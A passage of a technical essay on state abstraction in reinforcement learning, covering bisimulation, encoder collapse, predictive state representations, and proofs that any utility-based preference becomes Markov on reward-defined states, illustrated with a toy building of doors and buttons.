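The next table shows how many rooms the algorithm finds for each label.

| Label | PRESS | DOOR | MATCH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | All one state | All one state | All one state |
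| Success or failure | One | Two | Two |
| Reward (for DOOR, paid at the door) | One | One | Two |
| Observations, plain walls | One | One | One |
| Observations, painted walls | Two | Two | Two |
| The three places, taken as given | One | One | One |
| The seven histories, taken as given | Two | Two | Two |

The number of rooms depends on the agent's preference only in the rows for success and reward.

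### Bisimulation relative to an output

Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, build the label into the definition of a system. A system has a transition rule t, which gives the probability of each next state, and an output map o, which attaches to each state whatever the agent receives there. Let f be a function from the states of a system X to the states of a smaller system Y. It preserves the system if two equations hold for all states and actions:

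t_Y(y′ | f(x), a) = Σ t_X(x′ | x, a), summing over the states x′ with f(x′) = y′

o_Y(f(x)) = o_X(x)

The equation for t is Dean and Givan's homogeneity, since it requires any two states that f merges to have the same probability of moving to each block. The equation for o allows f to merge two states only if they have the same output. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model-irrelevance abstractions are exactly the functions that satisfy both equations.

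If the output is the reward, the equation for o requires the abstract state to predict the reward. Since the reward also depends on the action, the output can be a list with one reward per action. Under MATCH, the list is (1, 0) after the left door and (0, 1) after the right, so the two cases need different abstract states. If the output is an observation, the abstract state determines the current observation and the probabilities of the next one.

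Predicting the next observation is a weaker requirement than satisfying both equations, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Suppose each door leads into a corridor, both corridors lead to identical-looking rooms, and each room has a different exit sign. If we merge the corridors, we can still predict the next observation, which is "room" either way, but the equation for t fails because the corridors lead to rooms that have to stay separate.

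If every state has the same output, the equation for o always holds, and sending all states to a single one satisfies the equation for t, so the states collapse again. If each state's output is the state itself, no two states can merge. So "the coarsest bisimulation" of an environment has no definite meaning until someone specifies the output.

### The same collapse in trained networks

In most current work, a neural network called an encoder turns an image or a history into a short list of numbers, which serves as the state. One way to train it is self-prediction, in which a second network predicts the encoder's next list from its current list and the action. This is trivial if the encoder always outputs the same list. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an encoder that outputs 0 for everything, and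 *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about any constant. Such an encoder puts everything into one state, which is the partition with one block, and training can reach this result because nothing in the objective rules it out.

Allen and colleagues wanted an objective that works when rewards are rare or absent. Requiring Markov states is not enough, they noticed, because a single abstract state is trivially Markov. So they also require that what the abstract state reveals about the original state not change when we know the earlier abstract states and actions. Applied to the seven histories, this condition rejects the merged room, because we can't tell which door the agent used from knowing that it is in the room, but we can if we also know that its last action was to go left. The condition therefore gives two rooms even under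 PRESS, where the door affects neither reward nor observation, but only because "left" and "right" were already separate original states.

"Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses a training objective with two main parts. Given two consecutive abstract states, one network predicts which action the agent took, and another distinguishes real consecutive pairs from shuffled ones. An encoder that maps every state to the same abstract state fails at both tasks. Predicting the action is not enough to guarantee a Markov abstraction, and the paper gives a four-state MDP in which the action can always be recovered but the abstraction is not Markov.

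The first test used a 6 × 6 grid in which the agent sees only a noisy image of its position. The agent moved at random, with no rewards and no end to the episode, and the encoder trained on that experience. An agent then learned a navigation task from the frozen encoder's outputs. Over 300 runs, it learned as well as an agent that received the true coordinates, and better than agents whose encoders were trained to predict or reconstruct the images. The encoder trained only to guess actions did equally well, so this experiment does not show that both parts are necessary. The second test used simulated robots seen through a camera, with 10 runs per task. The encoder trained first without reward and then alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The method learned faster than the strongest baseline, which relies on random alterations of the images, in four environments and slower in one, usually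 with the same final score. It compared even more favorably with two methods based on bisimulation. Every agent in this second test eventually had access to reward.

Later work found that reward-based methods collapse too when the reward carries little information. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, by Luo and colleagues, describes a family of methods that train distances between encoded states to match a target. With |r₁ − r₂| for the difference in reward between two states under the current policy, the target is roughly

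d(s₁, s₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ × (distance between the next states)

Let D be the largest distance between any two states and ρ the largest difference in reward. Then D ≤ ρ + γD, so D ≤ ρ / (1 − γ). If the agent has never found a reward, ρ is 0 and every distance is 0. An agent that has not yet reached its goal is therefore likely to lose the distinctions it needs to look for it. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) relates this collapse to how much rewards vary under the current policy, and warns that the collapse can make it harder to find a better policy. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces the difference in reward with a difference in predicted reward, so the distinctions come from the reward predictor. It contains a proof that the average distance then stays above zero even among states where no action earns a reward.

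Ni and colleagues studied a remedy that adds no label. If training can adjust both the prediction and its target, it can lower the error by making all targets alike. Many methods therefore hold the target fixed during each update, or compute it with a slowly changing copy of the encoder. For linear networks, under idealised training, Ni and colleagues prove that this preserves the number of independent dimensions the encoder started with. The random starting weights therefore guarantee some distinctions, and training determines which ones. On simulated walking robots, their encoders started with all 50 dimensions in use. When the target could move, the encoders fell to far fewer dimensions and the agents scored worse. With a fixed or slowly changing target, the encoders lost far fewer dimensions. This protects against collapse in practice, but it does not change the definition, so a single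 state still satisfies the self-prediction condition.

*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) reports that the reward label contributed almost nothing on a navigation task, where the error in predicting reward fell nearly to zero early in training and stayed there. The final method drops reward prediction and relies on transitions and a regulariser, VICReg, which rules out the constant encoder by penalising encoders whose outputs stop varying.

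### Reward-based and reward-free states under distraction

Since some label is necessary, it matters which distinctions each kind keeps and discards. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) points out that training an encoder to reconstruct every pixel does not teach it to ignore irrelevant ones. Like the observer in the painted building, such an encoder would have to treat the two rooms as different states whatever the agent wants.

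Ni and colleagues tested how noise in the observations affects agents that learn to predict them. They added between 16 and 256 random numbers to the observations of simulated robots and compared encoders that predict the next observation with encoders that predict only their own next output. With 12 runs per setting, performance fell much faster for the agents that predicted observations as the noise increased. Agents with neither prediction task did even worse, which surprised Ni and colleagues, because those agents had no need to predict the noise. On 20 grid puzzles with clean observations, where agents were rewarded only for completing the task, predicting observations did best. Every agent also learned values from reward, so the experiments don't test whether prediction can replace reward.

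Luo and colleagues came closer to separating the two. They compared seven methods, five of which use reward-based distances, on 20 tasks with numerical observations and 14 with images, under 370 combinations of task and noise. To measure how well an encoder ignores noise, they take the average distance between outputs for the same underlying state with different noise (Pos) and the average distance for randomly chosen pairs of observations (Neg). The score is

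(Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

An encoder scores 1 if it ignores the noise completely and still tells states apart, and 0 if it matches the same state no better than it matches random pairs.

Most methods train their encoder on several objectives at once, so good results don't show which objective was responsible. Luo and colleagues therefore trained a separate encoder on each objective, using six tasks with numerical observations and the same kind of agent to collect all the data. Self-prediction alone filtered out noise better than the reward-based distances did. Adding reward prediction to self-prediction helped only a little, and adding a reward-based distance generally did not help.

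Their scores for full agents on the same six tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000, support the same conclusion. With a standard normalisation step, DeepMDP, which predicts the reward and its own next state, averages about 790. DBC, which adds a reward-based distance to those two predictions, averages about 312, less than the 546 of an agent with no extra objective. SimSR, another distance-based method, averages about 772, but its score drops sharply without self-prediction. A method that uses a reward-based distance can therefore succeed for other reasons.

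These results do not show that reward is unnecessary. An agent trained on reward gathered the data, and a slowly changing target protected the encoder that trained on self-prediction. The noise in these tasks was also new at every step and therefore unpredictable, which probably helps self-prediction discard it. By contrast, a background video that always plays in the same order is predictable, so an encoder that keeps track of the frame can predict its own next output perfectly. The score also depends on reward, since something counts as noise only if it changes independently of the agent and never affects the reward.

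### Why a learned state space is weak evidence

Suppose researchers train an encoder on an agent's histories and rewards, and then find that the reward depends only on the encoder's output and the action. This does not show that the agent's preferences are state-based, because training an encoder to predict reward means adjusting it until the reward depends only on its output and the action. For an agent with MATCH, the encoder would learn two rooms, and a Markov reward would fit them. If no Markov reward fitted, that would show only that training had failed, the encoder was too small, or it had not received the whole history.

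Removing the reward predictor does not always solve the problem. Ni and colleagues prove that if an encoder predicts its own next state and its outputs also determine Q*, then the reward is recoverable from them:

R(z, a) = Q*(z, a) − γ Σ P(z′ | z, a) max Q*(z′, a′)

Here z is the encoder's output, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. This is the Bellman equation rearranged. An encoder that learns values alongside self-prediction therefore encodes the reward in its states even if its objective has no reward-prediction term. Before calling an encoder's states reward-free, we would have to check everything that shaped the encoder.

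Allen and colleagues' grid is a better test, because the encoder finished training before there was any reward. The agent then learned a navigation task from the encoder's output as well as it did from the true coordinates. This is some evidence that the task's reward depends on the state, since the states could not have been fitted to the task. If the task had been to return by a different route, the encoder would have given the same output for each square on the way out and on the way back, so the agent could not have told which squares to avoid.

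## Defining state by predicted observations alone

An encoder's states depend on how its training went, so they can't determine which histories count as the same state. A definition based only on what the agent could still observe avoids both training and reward. Two histories then belong to the same state if, whatever the agent does from now on, its possible future observations have the same probabilities after either history.

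### Histories with the same future

Take a sequence of future actions with an observation after each, such as "press, then see the button in". Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, call such a sequence a test. Write p(q | h) for the probability of the observations in test q if the agent starts from history h and takes the actions in q. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent when

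p(q | h) = p(q | h′) for every test q

Each block of equivalent histories is an observation-only predictive state.

In the original building, every test has the same probability after "left" as after "right", so the two histories share a state. PRESS, DOOR and MATCH all have a single room state, as they did when the splitting algorithm started from observations. The four states are outside, room, button in and button out.

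The condition covers every test, including those with actions the agent would never take. Suppose a visitors' book in the room lists which door each visitor used. The test "open the book, then see 'left'" has probability 1 after the left door and 0 after the right, so the room becomes two states. This holds even for an agent with PRESS, which has no reason to open the book.

A test fixes its actions in advance, but equal test predictions also imply equal predictions for an agent that reacts to what it sees. Suppose the agent follows the same rule for reacting to later observations after h and after h′. After h, the probability of a particular run q of actions and observations is p(q | h) times the probability that the rule picks those actions along the way. The second factor is the same after h′, so if p(q | h) = p(q | h′), the run is equally likely after either history.

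We have to keep the agent's own choices out of the comparison. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, study processes without input. They group pasts that give the same probabilities for every future, and call these groups causal states. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, extend this to processes with inputs by comparing the probabilities of future outputs given the future inputs. They point out that without conditioning on the future inputs, we need to know where the inputs come from.

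In the building, the inputs are the agent's actions. An agent with MATCH presses after the left door and waits after the right, so it will see the button in after the left door and out after the right. If we compared what this agent will actually see, we would find two rooms, and its preference would be part of the definition of state. For an agent that always presses, we would find one. In *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019) define state in terms of future actions and observations together. Taken literally, their definition has this problem, although the networks they train predict observations.

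### Updating the state and losing nothing

A planner needs to update the state from the last state, the last action and the new observation, without going back to the full history. Predictive states allow this. Let h and h′ be equivalent, and suppose the agent takes action a and observes o after each. For any test q,

p(q | hao) = p(aoq | h) / p(ao | h)

Here hao is h followed by a and o, and aoq is the test that begins with a and o and continues with q. The right-hand side contains only probabilities of tests from h, and these are the same from h′. Therefore p(q | hao) = p(q | h′ao) for every q, so the two longer histories are also equivalent. Shalizi and Crutchfield use the same ratio in their proof for processes without actions.

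All histories in a block therefore have the same probability of moving to each block under any given action, because this is the total probability of the observations that lead there. This makes predictive states homogeneous in Dean and Givan's sense, so they always meet the transition condition of model-irrelevance.

Predictive states are also the coarsest grouping of histories that predicts as well as the full history. If a grouping's blocks alone determine p(q | h) for every test q, then two histories in the same block have the same probability for every test, so they belong to the same predictive state. Any such grouping is therefore either finer than the predictive states or identical to them.

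Shalizi and Crutchfield prove a stronger result, which counts a grouping of histories as predicting as well as the full history if it leaves as little uncertainty on average. Suppose a red light always follows one history and a green light always follows another. If the two histories are equally common, merging them leaves one bit of uncertainty about the light, where before there was none. In general, a mixture of different predictions is more uncertain than those predictions are on average, so a grouping that predicts as well as the causal states cannot merge histories with different predictions, except on a set of histories with total probability zero. Shalizi and Crutchfield also prove that the causal states need the least memory of any grouping that predicts this well. Any other grouping that predicts as well with the same memory is identical to the causal states, apart from histories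 of probability zero.

These results are about predicting futures of every length. If we only want to predict the next observation, a coarser grouping may be enough, as with the two corridors in the last section.

Predictive states can be much simpler than a record of recent observations. Barnett and Crutchfield describe a process that produces 0s and 1s, with the 1s always in runs of even length. After an even number of 1s in a row, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after an odd number it must be 1. No fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to tell which case applies, because runs can be arbitrarily long. Yet the process has only two causal states, "even" and "odd".

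Barnett and Crutchfield also show that a channel's inputs affect how often each state occurs. One of their channels stays in a single state if every input is 1, but spends half its time in each of two states if a fair coin chooses the inputs. An agent's preferences likewise affect which predictive states it visits, but not which ones exist.

### A matrix of histories and tests

Singh and colleagues put all the probabilities in a matrix with a row for each history and a column for each test. Two histories are equivalent exactly when their rows are identical. The next table gives part of the matrix for the building. As before, when outside, action 1 takes the left door and action 2 takes the right door. In the room, action 1 presses and action 2 waits. Neither action changes anything afterwards.

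| History | 1, see room | 1, see button in | 1, see button out | 2, see button in | 2, see button out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either door, then press | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either door, then wait | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The seven histories have four different rows, one for each predictive state.

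The rank of a matrix is the largest number of rows such that none is a weighted sum of the others. In this case it is four. The rank also equals the largest number of independent columns, and Singh and colleagues choose that many columns as core tests, q₁ to q_k. The probability of any other test t is then a weighted sum of theirs:

p(t | h) = m₁ p(q₁ | h) + … + m_k p(q_k | h)

The weights depend on t but not on h. The probabilities of the core tests therefore contain everything needed for prediction, and a model that uses them as its state is a predictive state representation.

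The rank can be far smaller than the number of predictive states. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and flips it repeatedly. One coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. If there have been d more heads than tails, the odds that it is the 0.6 coin are 1.5ᵈ to 1. Each value of d gives a different probability of heads on the next flip, so there are infinitely many predictive states. But every prediction is a mixture of the predictions for the two coins, so the rank is only 2.

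We can take "heads" and "tails" as the core tests. The probability of two heads in a row is then

0.76 × p(heads) − 0.24 × p(tails)

Before the first flip, this gives 0.76 × 0.5 − 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.26. After one head, we divide by the probability of that head, as in the proof above, so the probability of another head becomes 0.26 / 0.5 = 0.52.

The usual model of such a situation is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), whose state the agent cannot see directly. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman and Sutton, 2001) shows that a system never needs more core tests than its smallest POMDP has states. Singh and colleagues add that some systems with a finite number of core tests have no finite POMDP, and cite one of rank 3. This can happen because the weights in a predictive state representation can be negative, like the −0.24 above, while the probabilities in a POMDP cannot.

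For preferences, the number of different rows matters more than the rank. A reward can be any function of the predictive state and the action, so for the two coins it can be any function of d. Planning methods often allow only rewards that are weighted sums of the core tests' probabilities. This is much more restrictive when there are infinitely many states and only two core tests. In the building, the rank equals the number of states, so the restriction excludes no rewards.

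### Whether the current observation counts

Because the definition uses only predictions of future observations, a state can omit what the agent is currently observing. Barnett and Crutchfield's simplest example is a biased coin. Earlier flips don't affect later ones, so all pasts are equivalent and there is only one causal state, which doesn't include the side that just came up. A reward that depends only on the state can't represent a preference for seeing heads, because that reward never changes. The state includes the current symbol only if that symbol affects what comes next. In another of their examples, a 0 is never followed by another 0, so the last symbol determines the causal state.

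The same thing can happen in the building. Suppose the room is sometimes red and sometimes blue, chance decides which, and the agent can no longer see the walls once it has pressed or waited. The colour has no effect on anything the agent will see later, so the red room and the blue room are the same state. An agent that simply prefers red rooms then has a preference that is not Markov relative to these states. The reward for going in would have to be the same whichever colour came up, and so would the reward in the room. (If the left door always led to the red room, the agent could get the reward at the door, as with DOOR.)

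One fix is to include the current observation in the state. Two histories then share a state only if they have the same future probabilities and end with the same observation. The agent can still update this state, because the update already uses the new observation. Being in the red room can now earn its own reward.

Zhang, Luo and Baltieri's definition of a system, described in the last section, already does this because it attaches the output to the state. Barnett and Crutchfield instead attach each output to the move from one state to the next.

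If Dean and Givan's splitting algorithm starts from histories labeled by the agent's current observation, it finds the predictive states, with the current observation included. The blocks of any homogeneous grouping that never merges histories with different current observations determine the probability of every one-step test, and therefore of every longer test, so the grouping cannot merge histories with different futures. The predictive states themselves form such a grouping, so they are the coarsest one. This is why the algorithm found two rooms in the painted building when it started from observations.

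The other fix is to leave the states as they are and give the reward when the observation arrives. The reward is then r(s, a, o′), where o′ is the next observation, and its expected value is

R(s, a) = Σ p(ao′ | s) r(s, a, o′)

The sum is over the possible next observations. If the room turns out red with probability 0.3, and the reward is 1 for a red room and 0 otherwise, then going in has an expected reward of 0.3. The expected reward depends only on the state and the action, so the agent can plan as usual.

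The two fixes give different results for MATCH. Suppose the left door always leads to a red room and the right door to a blue one, so that MATCH amounts to pressing in red rooms and waiting in blue ones. If the state includes the current colour, each combination of colour and action can have its own reward, so MATCH is Markov. If the reward comes on arrival, the agent can be rewarded for seeing red, but it is then in the same state as an agent that saw blue. Pressing must give both agents the same reward, so MATCH is not Markov.

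Including the current observation also brings back irrelevant detail. If a screen in the room shows a new random digit at every step, the digit predicts nothing, so the future-only definition ignores it. Including the current observation splits the room into ten states, one for each digit. We still include it from here on, because otherwise even a simple preference for something the agent can see might not count as state-based. In the original building the choice makes no difference, since the room looks the same after either door.

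Under either convention, the states depend on the agent's sensors. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes causal states as the coarsest grouping that keeps all the available information about a given series of observations. A colour-blind agent would therefore have only one state for the whole painted building.

### Rewards that the predictive state can't represent

Two histories can lead to the same predictive state and still differ in reward. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, prove that in some POMDPs the expected reward is not a function of the predictive state and the action.

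Their worked example is a corridor of five cells. The agent earns a reward for picking up a load at one end and another for dropping it off at the other. It sees whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between, but not whether it is carrying a load. There are ten hidden states, since the agent can be in any of five cells with or without a load, but the rank is only five because the load never affects what the agent will see.

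The agent can return to the loading end empty, after dropping off its load, or still loaded, after turning back halfway. It predicts the same observations in both cases, but it earns a reward for loading only if it is empty. Its history shows which case it is in, so the predictive state discards something the agent knows. The same thing happens to the door under MATCH.

Baisero and Amato mostly study rewards that are weighted sums of the core tests' probabilities. For each action, the reward is a list of ten numbers, one for each hidden state. The predictive state can represent the reward exactly only if each list is a weighted sum of the lists of core-test probabilities. In the corridor, these probabilities are the same with and without a load, so the predictive state can represent the reward exactly only if the reward is also the same with and without a load.

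When no weighted sum matches the rewards exactly, the closest one is used, which in this case replaces each pair of rewards with its average. If loading earns 1, the agent now gets ½ whether or not it already has a load. It can collect this reward repeatedly near the loading end, so it has no reason to cross the corridor. Baisero and Amato call this a catastrophic failure. They also checked POMDPs from a well-known collection and found that a non-trivial number do not allow an exact match.

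Their solution is a reward-predictive state, which predicts rewards as well as observations but doesn't require the agent to observe its rewards. Its optimal policies match those of the original POMDP. But the state then depends on the reward, and MATCH has two rooms again.

The information states of Subramanian and colleagues (2022) also depend on reward. Ni and colleagues restate the definition as model-irrelevance applied to histories. Its condition on transitions holds if the agent can update the state from the previous state, the action and the new observation, and if the state determines the probabilities of the next observation.

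Predicting one observation ahead is enough here because the state can be updated. The probability of a two-step test is the probability of the first observation given the state, times the probability of the second given the updated state, and longer tests work the same way. This argument fails without the updating condition. Ni and colleagues note that in a POMDP, a representation can predict the next observation perfectly but be unable to predict the one after it.

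### Comparison with the five reward-based conditions

Ni and colleagues prove that four ways of grouping histories can be ordered so that each is at least as fine as the next. The order is their "observation-predictive" abstraction, model-irrelevance, Q*-irrelevance and policy-irrelevance. This extends part of Li and colleagues' ordering from states to histories.

A state defined only by predicted observations does not always keep as much information as a state defined by reward. Ni and colleagues' observation-predictive abstraction must also predict the expected reward. Their proof derives the condition on transitions from updating and observation prediction together, but it assumes the condition on rewards. Without that assumption, the observation-only predictive state has no fixed place in the ordering of abstractions by how much they keep.

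The next table gives the number of rooms in the original building and in a version where each door has its own exit sign, which the agent sees only after pressing or waiting. The agent receives all rewards for PRESS and MATCH in the room.

| Building and preference | Observations only | Observations and reward (Ni and colleagues) | Model-irrelevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, PRESS | One | One | One |
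| Original, MATCH | One | Two | Two |
| Exit signs, PRESS | Two | Two | One |
| Exit signs, MATCH | Two | Two | Two |

The observation-only state keeps the differences that the agent can ever see and drops the rest, whether or not they affect reward. In the original building under MATCH, it merges two histories that all five conditions keep apart. With exit signs under PRESS, it keeps the rooms apart although all five conditions would merge them. So in general it is neither finer nor coarser than any of the five.

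The two approaches are compatible when the reward for each action is the same throughout each predictive state. Predictive states always satisfy the condition on transitions, so they then satisfy model-irrelevance and therefore the other four conditions too. Whether the rewards are the same can depend on their timing, as it did in PRESS when part of the reward moved to the door. Changing the timing does not change the predictive states, so we can hold them fixed and ask whether any timing makes the rewards the same throughout each state. If one does, the preference is Markov relative to these states.

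Zhang, Lipton and colleagues claim that causal states are the same as the coarsest bisimulation. In their setting, the reward depends only on the observation and the action, which excludes MATCH in the original building. The causal states therefore plausibly contain enough to determine the reward, at least if they include the current observation, but they are not always the coarsest states that do.

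Zhang, Lipton and colleagues define bisimulation with reward, so in their example of a robot washing dishes in a kitchen, bisimulation ignores the wallpaper. But a robot that will see the wallpaper again has a different predictive state for each pattern. The claim would hold if bisimulation labelled states by observation, as Zhang, Luo and Baltieri's definition allows.

Their method is meant to learn states that do not depend on the task. But Ni and colleagues list it among the methods that predict reward as well as the next observation, so for an agent with MATCH it would learn two rooms, like the reward-trained encoder in the last section.

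## Why a state defined with reward makes every preference state-based

Whenever reward helped define the building's states, MATCH got two rooms, which made it state-based. Every preference that has a utility function becomes state-based in the same way, in every environment, because we can compute a reward from the preference and then the states from that reward.

### From the preference to the states

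Take any utility function U that assigns a number to each finite history, and suppose for now that every run ends after a fixed number of steps. Write hao for the history h followed by action a and observation o. The formula of Bowling and colleagues from the first section turns U into a reward for each step:

r(h, a, o) = U(hao) − U(h)

Two histories h and h′ go in the same block if, for every sequence of future actions, the future observations and rewards have the same joint probabilities after h as after h′. This is the observation-only predictive state, except that it predicts rewards too.

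The reward then depends only on the block, the action and the next observation. After h and a, the observation o always comes with the reward r(h, a, o), so the probability of seeing o together with a reward of x is p(o | h, a) if x = r(h, a, o) and 0 otherwise. These probabilities are the same for every history in a block. So if o can follow a after one of these histories, it can follow a after the others too, with the same reward.

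The next block also depends only on the current block, the action and the next observation. If h and h′ are in the same block, the ratio of probabilities from the last section, now with rewards included, is the same for both, so hao and h′ao are also in the same block.

The blocks therefore form an MDP. As in the first section, the rewards along a trajectory add up to its utility minus that of the empty history. The expected total reward of a gamble is its expected utility minus a constant, so rewards and utilities rank all gambles in the same order. The preference is Markov relative to these blocks. (Averaging r over the possible next observations, as in the last section, gives a reward that depends on the block and action alone.)

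The proof uses no property of U, so it applies to MATCH, to the walker who wants a different way home, and to preferences that nobody has ever had. In the worst case, every history gets its own block. Haskell's preference memory is a way to avoid this.

Usually there are fewer blocks than histories, but there can still be many. Suppose a building has 20 pairs of doors in a row with identical rooms between them, and the agent wants its sequence of lefts and rights to read the same backwards. Success has utility 1, and every other history has utility 0. Nothing the agent sees depends on its choices, so there are 21 observation-only states, one for each number of doors still ahead. With reward included, the states also have to record the choices that the agent must still mirror. Halfway through there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 blocks, because each first half calls for a different second half. The whole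 building has 3,079 blocks, compared with 2,097,151 histories. The preference counts as state-based on the 3,079 blocks, just as PRESS does on its three or four. The size of the added memory could measure how far a preference is from being state-based, but the label "state-based" doesn't reflect it.

Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that this construction shows little. They study the reward hypothesis, the idea that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. They write that, given von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, the hypothesis holds "trivially" if the reward may depend on the whole history. They add that a bounded agent may be unable to compute such a reward, because doing so requires a complete memory of the past. To get a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, they have to add a fifth condition on the preference.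 That condition excludes some preferences because the modeller can no longer choose the states to suit the agent.

### Where the proof needs more

The proof starts from a utility function, so it covers only agents that rank gambles by expected utility. An agent might instead score a gamble by its average total minus three times the variance. This agent prefers a sure total of 1 to a sure total of 0. If each option is mixed half and half with a sure total of 0, the first becomes a fifty-fifty chance of 1 or 0, which scores ½ − 3 × ¼ = −¼. The second is still a sure 0 and scores 0, so the preference reverses. This violates independence, so no utility function represents the agent's ranking. Splitting states doesn't help, because summing rewards would still give each trajectory a total, and those totals would be a utility function.

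Bowling and colleagues find the same conflict in agents that maximise one expected total while keeping another above a floor. Such an agent may reject a gamble because it would take the second total below the floor. If we mix both options with a third that is well above the floor, the mixture containing the rejected gamble may meet the floor and be preferred. So the claim that a preference is state-based on reward-defined blocks excludes only what the four conditions already exclude.

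Even this exclusion can shrink when histories contain more detail. Suppose an agent would rather let a fair coin decide whether it presses the button than press or wait for sure. With only two outcomes, "pressed" and "waited", no utility function fits, because the coin's expected utility is the average of the two outcomes' utilities and can't be higher than both. But if the agent sees the coin land, "flipped, then pressed" is a different history from "pressed", and U can assign higher values to histories with a flip. The extra detail plays the same role here as the second room does for MATCH.

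Runs that never end raise a different problem, because some utilities over them are not the sum of any rewards. For example, an agent might have utility 1 if it presses a button infinitely often and 0 if it doesn't. No rewards add up to this utility, even if each reward can depend on the entire history so far. Suppose some did. If the agent kept pressing for ever, the running total would approach 1, so it can press until the total is above ⅔. If it then stopped for ever, the total would approach 0, so it can wait until the total is below ⅓. If it keeps alternating like this, it presses infinitely often, so its total should approach 1, yet the total keeps falling below ⅓.

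Continuity rules out such cases. Here it means that two infinite histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. (Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity is a different condition, about mixtures.) We can then give each finite history the lowest utility of any of its continuations, and the step rewards add up as before. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study agents with utilities over whole histories and prove that an optimal policy exists when the utility is continuous. They warn that there is often none for goals about the infinite tail of a history. A simple case with no optimal policy is an agent that wants to press once, as late as possible, with utility 1 − 1/n for a first press at step n and 0 for never pressing. Rewards for this utility exist, but whenever the agent presses, it would have done better to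 wait one more step.

Discounting with bounded rewards requires more than continuity. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, note that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, two histories that agree on their first t − 1 steps can differ in utility by at most

γᵗ⁻¹ / (1 − γ)

Conversely, if the differences in utility shrink at least as fast as γᵗ⁻¹, dividing the change in utility at step t by γᵗ⁻¹ gives bounded rewards, so the theorem also holds with discounting. Bowling and colleagues avoid infinite histories by preferring one policy to another if, from some length onwards, the finite histories it produces are always at least as good.

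### One state per action

The joint predictions in the proof form a condition slightly stricter than model-irrelevance, which compares only average rewards. The weaker conditions in the table of five allow coarser blocks, which make it even easier for an agent to count as state-based.

Shah's 2018 construction from the first section can be written as a reward function that gives 1 whenever the agent does what its policy π would do after that history, and 0 otherwise. Any behaviour is therefore optimal for some reward function of this kind. Everitt and colleagues had made the same point two years earlier, in a study of agents that can rewrite their own goals. In that setting, it implies that an agent able to choose its utility function can bring about any future policy. Both arguments require only that the agent has a policy, not that it has a preference in the ordinary sense.

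We can work out Q* for this reward. Let the run go on for ever, with a discount factor γ below 1. After any history, the agent can earn 1 at every later step by following π, which is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). So

Q*(h, a) = 1 + γ/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ) if a = π(h)

Q*(h, a) = γ/(1 − γ) for every other action

With γ = 0.9 these values are 10 and 9. They depend on the history only through π(h), the action the policy picks. If the policy picks the same action after two histories, then Q* is the same after both for every action, so the two histories can share a block under Q*-irrelevance. Any deterministic agent in any environment therefore has at most as many Q*-blocks as it has actions.

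Each block is effectively a label for an action, so the claim that this agent's choice depends only on its state means that its choice depends only on what it chooses.

This argument assumes that the run never ends. In an episode of fixed length, Q* also depends on how many steps remain, so the limit becomes the number of actions times the number of steps. If the agent's actions can make an episode longer, π may not even be optimal, because one wrong action now could add several more steps with reward. We can prevent this by giving no reward after the first deviation from π. In an endless run, this change adds one block, which contains the histories in which the agent has already deviated.

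An agent in a room that never changes separates the five conditions. It presses a button at prime-numbered steps and waits at all others. The button springs back at once, so the agent always sees the same thing.

| How we define the state | Number of states |
| --- | --- |
| Observations only | 1 |
| Model-irrelevance, with Shah's reward | Infinitely many |
| Q*-irrelevance, with Shah's reward | 2 |
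| a*-irrelevance, with Shah's reward | 2 |
| Policy-irrelevance, with any reward that makes the agent optimal | At most 2 |

Model-irrelevance requires a state to predict all later rewards, and so the whole remaining pattern of primes. This gives infinitely many states, because no two steps have the same remaining pattern. If two steps d apart did, the pattern would repeat every d steps from then on. Then for any large enough prime p, the numbers p + d, p + 2d and so on would all be prime, but p + pd is divisible by p. Qπ-irrelevance also gives infinitely many states, at least for γ below ½, because the value of pressing at every step then determines the whole remaining pattern.

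Under a*-irrelevance there are again two states, one for each best action, because the best action is worth 1/(1 − γ) after every history. Under policy-irrelevance there are never more states than actions, whatever the reward, because we can group histories by assigning each to one of its best actions. If states are defined by observations alone, there is only one state, and the agent's preference is not Markov, because one reward for pressing and one for waiting can't favour pressing at step 3 and waiting at step 4.

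Published limits on the number of states are much larger, because they have to hold for every reward. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, proves that grouping histories by value can solve the original problem even when the grouped process isn't Markov, and derives a limit that is the same for all problems. Majeed's thesis, *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), obtains such a limit from the fixed-width intervals of Q* described in the second section, with width ε for each of A actions. With rewards between 0 and 1, the number of states is at most

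⌈1 / (ε(1 − γ))⌉ᴬ

The brackets mean rounding up. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 10,000 states. The prime-number agent needs only two states because we chose its reward after seeing its behaviour. A later chapter replaces the bound's exponential dependence on the number of actions with a logarithmic one.

### The order of the quantifiers

Two claims sound alike:

- Existence claim: for every preference P, there is a state space S on which P is Markov.
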